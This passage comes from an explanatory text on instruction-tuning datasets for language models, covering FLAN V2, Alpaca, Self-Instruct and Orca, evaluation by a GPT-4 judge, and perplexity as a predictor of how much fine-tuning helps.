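(Wang and colleagues give the untuned 13B model's TruthfulQA score as 23.6 in their summary and 26.2 in their full results. The summary seems to have swapped the 7B and 13B figures.)

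The test used 500 hateful prompts about each of 14 groups, and a classifier judged the output. Untuned models received only the hateful text to continue, while tuned models received a request to complete it, so comparing tuned models with each other is fairer than comparing them with untuned ones.

Code-Alpaca raised the toxicity of the 13B model by 9 points but slightly lowered that of the 7B model, so these results don't show that programming data makes a model more hateful. A more likely explanation for the increase is that programming tasks gave the model practice in doing what a user asks and none in refusing. There were also large differences between the groups mentioned in the prompts, which are lost in the averages. The 13B model tuned on Alpaca wrote toxic text for 13% of the prompts about Native Americans and 94% of those about Chinese people.

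ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts, so learning from ChatGPT, its main teacher model, doesn't fully explain ShareGPT's result. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuned models learned to refuse too readily. ToxiGen can't detect this because every refusal counts as a success.

TruthfulQA partly guards against rewarding evasive answers, since they don't count as informative. The 13B ShareGPT model gave informative answers to 91.2% of the questions and more than doubled the untuned model's combined score. The 7B version was informative on only 76.4%, so part of its truthfulness came from evasive answers. The Alpaca model gave informative answers 99.9% of the time, but only about 40% of its answers were true.

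### Answer length and the judge

On AlpacaEval, the model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its comparisons, and the one tuned on FLAN V2 won 3.2%. Across the 13B models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers.

Wang and colleagues then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a rule that gives the win to whichever answer has more unique tokens. The rule's win rates were too high, but they followed GPT-4's closely, and a straight line fitted to the two sets of figures accounted for 91% of the variance. They don't believe GPT-4 was only counting words, because it performs well on other tasks.

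This high correlation has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may score answers higher simply because they are longer, or longer answers may be better for requests such as "Help me plan a week in Rome", which a model tuned on FLAN V2 would answer too briefly. Both are probably true to some extent.

Human ratings suggest that the judge's preferences can mislead. A 7B model tuned on a mixture with many GPT-written answers had a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for a 65B model tuned only on human-written data. But people who rated each answer on its own found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

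AlpacaEval win rates also changed little with the size of the base model. Going from 7B to 13B raised the untuned model's MMLU score by almost 11 points, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 3.2% for FLAN V2, from 21.4% to 21.9% for Alpaca and from 15.3% to 15.8% for Code-Alpaca. For these three datasets, the win rate depended almost entirely on the training data. AlpacaEval is useful for measuring the response style a model learns from a dataset, but it measures the model's knowledge and reasoning poorly.

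### Newer base models and equal numbers of examples

LLaMA 13B is now an old and weak model, and the twelve datasets differed in size. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, completing more than 1,000 training runs with twelve newer base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese. In most runs they trained on 1,000 examples from a dataset for ten epochs.

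Their ten datasets, all in English, include a cleaned edition of Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and three subsets of FLAN, but not ShareGPT or Evol-Instruct. The most similar datasets to those two are UltraChat, which consists of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, and Magicoder, a programming set made with the Evol-Instruct method. The researchers kept only the first request and reply of each UltraChat conversation, so the experiment does not measure the effect of multi-turn data.

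On average across the base models, Alpaca and UltraChat improved scores on most tests. FLAN lowered most scores, but not the one on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions from real users that also supplies some of FLAN's training examples. Magicoder improved programming and a fairly wide range of other abilities, while the two mathematics datasets mainly improved mathematics.

Harada and colleagues present these results as heat maps without values. An earlier paper from the same team gives figures for some of the same models (原田, 山内 and colleagues, 2025, *大規模言語モデルにおける Supervised Fine-tuningの包括的検証*, "a comprehensive examination of supervised fine-tuning in large language models"). The table shows how the scores of OLMo 7B, an English base model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed after training on 1,000 examples.

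| OLMo 7B | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | Natural Questions | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned score | 2.73 | 1.83 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 0.83 |
| Alpaca | +0.53 | +2.44 | +22.70 | +0.03 | +0.83 | +1.16 |
| Code-Alpaca | +0.38 | +1.83 | +22.77 | +1.33 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| FLAN Comprehension | −0.99 | −1.83 | +4.18 | +5.32 | −0.82 | −0.62 |
| FLAN Knowledge | −1.82 | −1.83 | +3.80 | +9.31 | −0.81 | −0.83 |
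| FLAN Reasoning | −1.21 | −1.22 | +12.95 | +6.10 | −0.40 | −0.71 |

The pattern is clear, but several of the scores are misleading. With five examples in the prompt, the untuned OLMo got almost nothing right on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it must have failed to answer in a form that the scoring program recognised. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 23.26 and the Alpaca model scored 24.51. Training on a thousand Alpaca examples therefore taught the model to pick an option, but there's no sign that it picked better than chance.

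The gains on Natural Questions are even more fragile. With one example in the prompt, as in the table, training on FLAN Knowledge raised the score by about 9 points. Without the example, it lowered the score from 15.71 to 11.25, while training on Code-Alpaca raised it to 22.83.

On HumanEval, the untuned OLMo solved three of the 164 problems. Tuning it on Alpaca raised that by four and tuning it on Code-Alpaca by three, a difference too small to show which dataset is better for programming.

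FLAN did poorly in Harada and colleagues' study, whereas FLAN V2 gave the best MMLU score of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues tested. The two studies used different data. Harada and colleagues' three subsets come from FLAN's 2021 edition and cover only ten academic datasets, such as TriviaQA and SQuAD, while FLAN V2 draws on hundreds and includes some step-by-step reasoning. Harada and colleagues also used prompts without answer options, so their FLAN training gave models no practice in choosing a letter, which may explain part of the difference on MMLU. Models trained on FLAN did worse in conversation in both studies, and FLAN's short answers are a likely cause.

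For three of the base models, the researchers repeated the training with 20,000 examples per dataset and found no consistent advantage over 1,000. The Japanese paper also reports that the datasets ranked in the same order at both sizes. This makes it less likely that ShareGPT led in the earlier study simply because it was one of the largest datasets, though nobody in either study tested this by training LLaMA 13B on a small sample of ShareGPT.

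### How much depends on the base model

The LLaMA results already show that the same dataset can have different effects on different base models. The table gives the change in each score after training on ShareGPT. (Wang and colleagues used a lower learning rate and shorter sequences for the 65B model, so size isn't quite the only difference.)

| Base model | MMLU | GSM8K | TydiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
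| LLaMA 7B | +13.0 | −0.5 | −15.6 | +0.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | +7.0 | +12.5 | −12.7 | +5.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | +2.6 | +9.0 | −25.2 | +9.3 |

Training on ShareGPT improved arithmetic and programming in the 13B and 65B models but not in the 7B model, perhaps because the larger models had more ability for the training to bring out. On MMLU, the 7B model gained the most, since its score had started near chance.

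Base models from different developers can differ even more. The Japanese paper reports that training on 1,000 examples lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, by an average of 49.0 points over the ten datasets. The average change for OLMo and for the Japanese model LLM-jp was zero. The score of a model that can solve only three problems can't fall far, whereas Qwen2.5 must have solved at least half of them before tuning. Yet its score on MBPP, another programming test, fell by only 4.1 points. The MBPP prompt contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt none, so Qwen2.5 could probably still program but had stopped giving its programs in the expected form.

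Harada and colleagues measured how much each dataset changed each test score for every base model. For each model, they then calculated how closely the gains on any two tests were correlated and how similar the effects of any two datasets were. The relations between tests were significantly more stable across base models than those between datasets. Scores on two mathematics tests tended to rise and fall together whatever the base model, but two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another.

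The effects of a dataset are still broadly predictable. The general tendencies were similar across base models, and models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and its Chinese and Japanese descendants, responded in much the same way. The language of a model's original training made surprisingly little difference. English-only tuning also improved scores on Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU, and these gains correlated closely with those on the English version. That is another reason to doubt that English data alone erased LLaMA's ability in other languages.

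More recent projects take into account that results depend on the base model. *OpenDataArena* (2025) tunes the same base model separately on each of more than 120 datasets and tests the results on over 22 benchmarks. Its follow-up, *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), lists the top five datasets separately for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. A developer can't tell from the LLaMA or OLMo results how Alpaca would affect a current model, but can find out with the same method, by tuning that model on each dataset and comparing the results.

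### Perplexity as a predictor

If a dataset's effect depends on the base model, it makes sense to look for a property that also depends on the base model. Harada and colleagues found one in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a particular language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right)$$

where the probabilities $p$ come from the untuned model, so the expression in brackets is its average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 5 means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens.

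In the earlier example, "Name a primary colour.", the model gave "Red", the full stop and the end marker probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. Suppose another dataset has the answer "Cyan.", for which the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Response | Product of the probabilities | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red. | 0.160 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Cyan. | 0.008 | 1.61 | 5.0 |

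Harada and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the training data under each base model and compared it with the average change in test scores. For many of the models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity gave larger gains. The average length of the examples correlated only modestly with the gains.

The similarity of a dataset's content to a test predicted even less. Similarity was measured with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a smaller language model. Its correlation with average gain was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would account for about 1% of the variance. Mathematics data did help with mathematics and code with programming, but across all the pairs of datasets and tests, similarity was a much worse guide than perplexity.

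Harada and colleagues suggest that a model can make better use of data close to its existing knowledge, because it has less to learn or unlearn. *TuneAhead* (2026), which describes a method for predicting tuning results, likewise treats high perplexity as a sign of mismatch with the model's original training. Its predictors include both the average loss and the spread of losses, since a dataset with a moderate average may combine very easy and very strange examples.

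A correlation across ten datasets can't show that low perplexity causes the gains. With one pair of figures per dataset, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing many base models adds data points but no datasets. Three of the ten datasets are subsets of FLAN. If they have high perplexity, as their bare answers suggest, FLAN alone could account for much of the correlation.

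Perplexity also depends on the length of the answers. Suppose that "Cyan." were followed by 20 tokens of predictable explanation, each with a probability of 0.80. The perplexity would drop from 5.0 to 1.5, though the answer itself would be just as unexpected. The source of the answers may matter too, because text written by a language model may well be more predictable to other language models than text written by people. A dataset such as Alpaca could then have low perplexity and good results for separate reasons.

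Perplexity also depends on which tokens are counted. The formula in *TuneAhead* covers the whole text of a dataset, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the perplexity of the response given its instruction. Prompts account for 92% of the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample of FLAN V2, compared with 30% in Alpaca, so perplexity over the whole text of FLAN V2 would mostly describe its passages and questions.

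It would also be unwise to pick the examples with the lowest perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several generated texts and found the lowest values for one made of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. Some data selection methods avoid both extremes. One of them, a baseline in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), keeps the examples between the 30th and 60th percentiles of perplexity.

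Experiments that vary familiarity directly give better evidence about cause. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) divided factual questions into five groups according to how well a model could already answer them, and tuned five models on each group. Scores on factual questions peaked at only 240 examples and often fell after that. With 1,920 examples, the results differed significantly between the groups, even though the topics were balanced. The experiment shows that the effect of training data can depend on how well the model could already answer the questions, even when the subject matter stays the same, though this kind of familiarity differs from how predictable a text is to the model.

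## FLAN V2: academic tasks rewritten as instructions

FLAN V2, which its developers at Google call Flan 2022, is the only one of the five datasets without a teacher model. A model tuned on it does well on exams but badly in conversation, in large part because of how the researchers built the dataset.

### From test item to instruction

The method of turning academic datasets into instructions dates from 2021. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, gathered 62 datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for an item's text. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative also produced requests to write a review. Where a task allows only certain answers, the instruction ends with a list of them, because a model might otherwise spread its probability over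 many ways of saying "yes".

One of their examples comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The passage says people can acquire Canadian citizenship by birth in Canada, by descent from a Canadian parent, by grant or by adoption. The question is whether someone with a Canadian grandfather can get citizenship, and the dataset's answer is "no". The table shows this item rewritten as two instructions. The table's wording is simpler than the original, and the reversed instruction is invented.

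| Version | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | (Passage) Can I get Canadian citizenship if my grandfather was Canadian? Options: no, yes | no |
| Reversed | (Passage) Write a question about this passage to which the answer is "no". | Can I get Canadian citizenship if my grandfather was Canadian? |

Templates save much labour, but the results can be clumsy. The BoolQ template starts with "Can we conclude that" and adds the question unchanged, which produces wording such as "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship". Errors in the source datasets also survive the conversion. In the translation example that Wei and colleagues print, the English sentence describes where the town of Nordenham is, while the German "translation" describes a 30-metre drop in the land at a place called Loyermoor.

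The instructions still make a difference. Wei and colleagues also trained models on the bare inputs and outputs, and on inputs preceded only by the names of the task and dataset. Models trained either way did substantially worse on kinds of task that were absent from the training data.

### The 2022 collection

Chung and colleagues at Google first used the larger collection in 2022, to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection's design and tests its parts separately. The paper counts 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, but warns that such totals depend on how a task is defined. Three sources make up nearly all of the training mixture.

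| Source | Contents | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021, extended | The 62 datasets above, plus new dialogue and programming tasks | 46% |
| Public Pool of Prompts (P3) | Academic datasets with crowd-written prompts, minus those already in Flan 2021 | 28% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | About 1,600 tasks, each with a definition and examples | 25% |

The remaining 1% or so presumably consists of the reasoning data. According to NLP News, nine datasets come with written-out explanations.

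The collection mixes three kinds of prompt, according to *The Flan Collection*, a blog post that accompanied the paper (Longpre and Roberts, 2023). Some prompts contain only the instruction. Others also contain solved examples of the same task, usually two, three or five. The third kind, called chain-of-thought, requires an explanation along with the answer.

Longpre and colleagues also reversed more tasks. In a reversed programming task, for example, the model sees the code and has to write the question it solves. The three large sources already contained some of these, so the researchers added reversed examples to the dialogue, programming and reasoning data, at a rate of three for every ten ordinary ones.

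To choose the weights, the researchers started from an equal mixture, left out one source at a time and ranked the sources by the effect on MMLU. The score was 47.3 with every source included, 44.7 without P3, 45.7 without Flan 2021 and 47.1 without the dialogue data. Dialogue and programming ranked last. The researchers then set the final weights partly by judgement.

This procedure favoured data that raise exam scores. The study's other tests covered question answering, reasoning problems and logical relations between sentences, and none required a long answer to an open request. Dialogue data might have improved such answers considerably, but these tests would not have shown it.

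### What each ingredient contributed

Longpre and colleagues ran ablations on T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. Each ablation retrained the model with one component removed. In the table, "examples" means solved examples in the test prompt, and "seen tasks" are eight question-answering and inference datasets in the training data.

| Training data | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples | BBH, with examples | Reasoning problems, no examples | Seen tasks, no examples |
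|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 35.8 | 73.8 |
| Without solved examples in prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 72.5 |
| Without chain-of-thought | 47.5 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 73.3 |
| Without added reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 32.2 | 73.8 |
| Without balanced weights | 45.4 | 45.8 | 24.3 | 32.3 | 71.2 |

Removing the training prompts with solved examples lowered MMLU by 13.7 points when the test prompt had examples and by 3 points when it had none. Including solved examples in as few as 5% of the training prompts greatly improved results on test prompts without them, and results were best with a share anywhere between 10% and 90%. The researchers had expected a trade-off between performance with and without examples, especially in a small model.

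Mixing prompt types didn't help everywhere, though. On reasoning problems prompted without examples, the model scored 3.1 points higher when its training included no solved examples. In the first version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues reported stronger performance "in all settings". The published version has "equivalent or stronger", which fits the table better.

The reversed tasks, in which the model writes a question for a given answer, had the largest effect on zero-shot MMLU. Leaving them out lowered the score by 8.6 points but didn't change results on tasks seen in training. The reversed tasks evidently helped the model with unfamiliar tasks, probably because they made the training more varied.

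Adding more tasks also helped. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on random selections of tasks, from 8 up to the full collection. MMLU scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, and only the smallest model's score peaked before all the tasks were included. Scores on tasks seen in training peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. A developer who needs only a few known tasks therefore has less reason to use the whole collection.

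In the earlier experiments, Wei and colleagues found that tuning on the 2021 data improved performance on unseen tasks in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but harmed it in models of 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. The gains of the 3-billion-parameter T5 are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of that kind, though T5 also differs in architecture and pretraining.

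The two editions give very different results even on the same base model. T5-XL scored 41.4 on MMLU after training on Flan 2021 and 50.3 after Flan 2022. With examples in the prompt, the scores were 34.8 and 52.4. Harada and colleagues' poor results for FLAN come from the 2021 edition, so they are weak evidence about FLAN V2.

### Long prompts, short answers and easy subjects

The citizenship example shows why FLAN V2's prompts are unusually long relative to its responses. The original passage has 75 words, and the question and options bring the prompt to about 90. Adding five solved examples of the same length would bring it to around 550. The response is still "no", so the model is trained to read a long text and then stop almost at once.

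Translations, summaries and reversed tasks need longer responses, of at least a sentence, and they raise the average to 31 tokens. But Wei and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens in their training, less than the average ShareGPT reply. According to NLP News, the outputs in Natural Instructions are too short to be of much use for long-form writing. Its successor has a quarter of the weight in FLAN V2. Even responses that explain their reasoning are brief, averaging 53 tokens in the collection of academic reasoning data that Wang and colleagues tested under the name CoT.

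Language has a large share because of the datasets chosen. Language-processing research has produced many datasets about language itself, on translation, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability, the meaning of a word in context and what a pronoun refers to.

The low difficulty ratings have a similar explanation. FLASK rates difficulty by how much knowledge an instruction requires, and in reading comprehension the passage supplies most of it. A reader can answer the BoolQ question without knowing Canadian law. Many of the questions without a passage come from school science or pub-quiz trivia.

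Tasks with a low difficulty rating can still be hard for models. FLAN includes Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote examples over three rounds, testing them against a model to find ones it got wrong. One item describes a singer who won one television show and came fifth in another despite consistently bad reviews from the jury, and the model must decide whether people on television disliked him. This takes careful reading but no specialist knowledge. FLAN V2 could therefore be hard for a 13B model and still rank near the bottom of FLASK's scale.

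### Good at exams, poor in conversation

FLAN V2 gave LLaMA 13B the best MMLU score of twelve datasets but a win rate of only 3.2% on AlpacaEval. Longpre and colleagues removed MMLU's tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, so the MMLU gain doesn't come from training on the exam, at least not directly. But MMLU is multiple choice, a format that FLAN V2 gives a model plenty of practice in. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests, which are rare in FLAN V2.

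The win rate may be low because the model can't give good answers to open requests, or because it has the necessary knowledge and reasoning but stops writing too soon. If it stops too soon, tuning it on longer responses to the same instructions might fix the problem.

Ye and colleagues tested this with the five models they had graded on FLASK, where the FLAN V2 model had scored below the others on most skills. They looked only at questions whose reference answer has fewer than five words. On these questions the gap shrank, especially in Logical Thinking and User Alignment, and the FLAN V2 model performed about as well as the others. They concluded that its low scores come from failing to write long responses, not from a lack of ability.

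The conclusion is plausible and fits how the model was losing points. Ye and colleagues measured the correlation between average answer length and the score on each skill across twelve other models.

| Skill | Correlation with answer length |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 0.76 |
| Completeness | 0.74 |
| Factuality | 0.40 |
| Logical Correctness | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | −0.73 |

A model that stops after a few words can hardly score well on Completeness, whatever it knows. (The twelve models range from a 7B model to GPT-4, so some of these correlations may reflect the fact that better models also write more.)

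But the short questions differ from the rest in more than answer length. A question with a four-word answer usually has a definite solution, such as a name, a number or a choice between options, and rarely requires a model to plan a document, weigh several considerations or adapt its tone to a reader. The FLAN V2 model could be bad at all three and still match the other models on short questions. Equal scores on those questions rule out a general loss of knowledge or reasoning, but they don't show that the model could write a good travel plan if it wrote more.

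The short questions may also have suited this model in particular. They resemble its training data in format, and some may come from the same datasets. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, is part of FLAN, and Ye and colleagues also cite it.

The other models may have done worse than usual. A model that writes three paragraphs when a question needs one word should lose points for Conciseness. Conciseness is part of User Alignment, one of the two abilities where the gap shrank most. The Logical Thinking questions may have been so hard that all five 13B models did similarly badly on them. Ye and colleagues show the scores only as charts and don't state how many questions the subset contains, so it is difficult to tell how similar the models were.

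A more direct test would be to block the FLAN V2 model's end marker until the answer reaches, say, 200 tokens. If the continuation were good, early stopping would be the main problem. If the model repeated itself or went off topic, preventing early stopping would not be enough to get good longer answers.

### Longer answers to the same kind of instruction

The datasets that Wang and colleagues tested on LLaMA 13B provide some evidence on response length. Their CoT data consist of academic tasks like FLAN V2's, but with human-written explanations. The CoT responses are almost the same length as those in Baize, a set of conversations in which ChatGPT played both the user and the assistant.

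| Training data | Mean response length (tokens) | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 31.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 53.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Baize | 52.8 | 10.0 | 21.9 |

With explanations in the training data, the model solved twice as many arithmetic problems, but its win rate stayed very low. The Baize model won more than three times as often as the CoT model, although their training responses were equally long on average, so average length can't be the whole cause. Baize contains the kind of request that people make of a chatbot, so a model can learn from it how much to write in reply. Baize also has twice as many examples and is written in ChatGPT's style, which GPT-4 may prefer as a judge. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about length from two other models, one of which consistently beat the other even though their answers were about equally long.

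Ye and colleagues suggested replacing FLAN V2's responses with longer ones but left this for future work. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft had done something similar a month earlier in *Orca* (2023). They took about five million instructions from the FLAN collection and added system messages that gave general directions, such as to think step by step and justify the answer. They collected ChatGPT's responses to all five million and GPT-4's responses to one million of them, then trained LLaMA 13B on the new responses.

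The resulting model, Orca, scored more than twice as high on BBH as Vicuna 13B, which was tuned from the same base model on ShareGPT conversations. On AGIEval, a collection of admission and professional exams, it scored 42% higher. It also did well on open-ended requests, where GPT-4 rated its answers at about 95% of the quality of ChatGPT's. FLAN's mostly academic instructions can therefore produce a capable conversational assistant when they are paired with different responses.

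Orca doesn't show that length made the difference. The new responses were longer, but they also contained explanations, came in some subjects from much stronger writers than the CoT data's annotators, and had the style that a GPT-4 judge tends to favour. Orca also used fifty times as many examples as the usual FLAN V2 sample. Its main comparison was with Vicuna, which was trained on different instructions. The proper control for the effect of the responses, a model trained on the same five million instructions with their original short answers, is missing. Separating length from explanation would take another model, trained on equally long responses that give no reasons.

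Rewriting can also change whether an answer is correct. *Orca*'s teacher models wrote new responses instead of expanding FLAN's reference answers, so they could introduce mistakes or correct existing ones. Mistakes can occur even when the rewriter is given the right answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (2023) uses a model to turn terse annotations for questions about images into fuller, more polite responses. The model sometimes followed its own misreading of the image instead of the correct annotation, and the researchers had to filter out the bad results.

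## Alpaca: instructions and answers written by a model

Researchers have tuned LLaMA on Alpaca's instructions with two sets of responses, one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and one from GPT-4, so Alpaca allows the comparison that *Orca* lacked. A language model also wrote the instructions, and how it wrote them explains much about the tasks they contain.

### Self-Instruct

Human writers are expensive, and many of the tasks they think of are ones that language researchers already know well. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a model do most of the writing instead. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of an input and output. They then used GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to extend the collection in repeated rounds of four steps:

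1. GPT-3 reads eight existing instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and adds new ones.
2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task, where only a few answers are possible, or as something else.
3. GPT-3 writes examples, normally the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it starts from each possible answer and writes an input to match, because otherwise one answer dominates. For a task on detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences.
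4. A program removes instructions that are too similar to existing ones, instructions that mention images or graphs, and faulty examples such as outputs that repeat the input. The remaining tasks join the collection.

The program measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and the shared series has $\ell$ words, the usual form of the score is

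$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

A new instruction stays only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one. Suppose the collection already contains "Give three tips for staying healthy", a real Alpaca instruction. The table shows the scores of two invented candidates.

| Candidate | Shared words in order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give three tips for staying safe online | 5 | 10/13 = 0.77 | Removed |
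| Suggest some ways to stay healthy | 1 | 2/12 = 0.17 | Kept |

The filter compares wording, so it removes a new request phrased like an earlier one but keeps an old request that has been reworded. The 52,000 different instructions may therefore contain far fewer different tasks.

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random 200 instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its average ROUGE-L score against the reference answers on 119 academic tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. The untuned GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Wang, Kordi and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples still had the right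 format or were partly correct, which may be enough to teach a model what an answer looks like.

Wrong answers do seem to harm models tuned on them. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on the same data, its MMLU score fell from 42.3 to 30.4. They attribute the drop to the weak teacher model.

### What Stanford changed

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. It also simplified the procedure. In the Stanford group's released code (tatsu-lab on GitHub), each request gives the model a numbered list of three seed tasks to continue. The model writes the instruction, input and output of each task together and stops before number 20, so one request can return up to 16 new tasks.

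This version has no separate step for classification tasks, so Alpaca may contain the one-sided examples that Wang, Kordi and colleagues tried to avoid. Its prompts also include only seed tasks, not instructions the model wrote earlier. At 16 tasks per request, Stanford would have needed at least 3,251 requests, and each seed task would have appeared in more than 50 of them on average.

The code keeps the 0.7 limit on similarity and adds filters that remove instructions of three words or fewer and any that contain one of 18 words and phrases, including "map", "music" and "plot". The list is meant to exclude tasks that a text model can't do, but it would also exclude a request to summarise the plot of *Hamlet*.

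Another filter removes instructions that begin with "Write a program". According to a comment in the code, text-davinci-003 often added this phrase to existing instructions, which made it unclear whether the answer should be a program or the result. The filter catches only that wording, but it is probably one reason coding isn't among Alpaca's largest domains.

### Why the requests are short and easy

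The table shows three of Alpaca's instructions with summaries of their responses. The last instruction comes from a random sample in the Alan Turing Institute's *Generating the prompts for experiments*.

| Instruction | Response |
|---|---|
| Give three tips for staying healthy. | Eat well, exercise and get enough sleep, in one short sentence each |
| What are the three primary colors? | The names of the colours |
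| What are the advantages of using a Scrum Agile methodology? | A list of benefits, starting with better communication and accountability |

These requests include no personal circumstances, whereas a real user might want health advice that suits a bad knee, or ask whether Scrum, a way of organising software projects, makes sense for a team of three. According to Stanford's description of the data, about 40% of the examples have an input, such as an article to summarise, but the model usually invented that too.

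Stanford's prompt to text-davinci-003 accounts for much of this. The prompt's opening, which is included in *alpaca inst gen*, a dataset of such prompts, is a request for 20 varied tasks that a GPT model can complete. The tasks should use different verbs, mix questions with commands and include types such as open-ended generation, classification and editing. The rest of the prompt limits instructions to one or two sentences and outputs to fewer than 100 words.

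Many editing and writing tasks would fall under Language, one of the largest domains in the sample of Alpaca that Ye and colleagues labelled. The limits on length also make difficult tasks less likely, because although some expert questions fit into a sentence, few can be answered well in under 100 words. Nothing in the prompt's opening requires expert knowledge either.

Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to the style of text-davinci-003. The 100-word limit explains the short answers at least as well, though both probably contributed. In FLASK's tests, where the limit did not apply, text-davinci-003 still often gave short responses that didn't fully address the request. It scored lowest on most skills among the commercial models Ye and colleagues compared.

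### Errors and attempts to remove them

In Taori and colleagues' first evaluation, five student authors compared answers from Alpaca 7B and text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training data, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. But when GPT-4 was the judge, Wang and colleagues' 7B model, tuned on the same data, won only 21.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. The requests also differed, because this second comparison used AlpacaEval, which adds 553 requests from other sources to the 252 in the students' test set.

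The Stanford team also found factual errors. The model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, for example, instead of Dodoma.

Volunteers soon began to correct the training data, partly by hand and partly with automatic rules. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *Donkii*, took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from the cleaned edition and paired each with the most similar example there. Three of the researchers judged the pairs without knowing which edition an example came from. After discussion, they agreed that 146 examples contained errors. This isn't an error rate for all of Alpaca, because the 300 came only from examples that the volunteers had changed or removed.

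In the three datasets they studied, the researchers found wrong facts and arithmetic, instructions with too little information, and answers that were related to a task without doing it, such as code for calculating an average instead of the average itself. In one of their sample items, the instruction is to identify the species of a bird. The input is only a placeholder for a picture, but the output is a confident answer naming a type of egret. Stanford's filter would miss such an item because it checks only the instruction for words such as "image".

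Stanford's code could also introduce errors by cutting answers short. It stops the model whenever the text "20." appears, so that the list ends before task 20. An answer that ended with "in 2020." would break off after "in 20", and the code would keep the incomplete answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, automated the search for bad examples. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and explain its rating. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original settings. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

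GPT-4 rated the new model's answers higher than the full Alpaca model's on all four sets of open-ended requests. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, because a judge may favour the first answer. Human raters also preferred the filtered version, though less decisively. Three of them compared the 13B models on 160 requests, and the majority favoured the filtered version 63 times and the full version 33 times, with 64 ties.

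The gains didn't extend to every benchmark. The table includes a control model trained on about 9,000 randomly chosen examples, as well as results on DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires counting or arithmetic.

| LLaMA 13B trained on | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| Highest-rated examples | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
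| All of Alpaca | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

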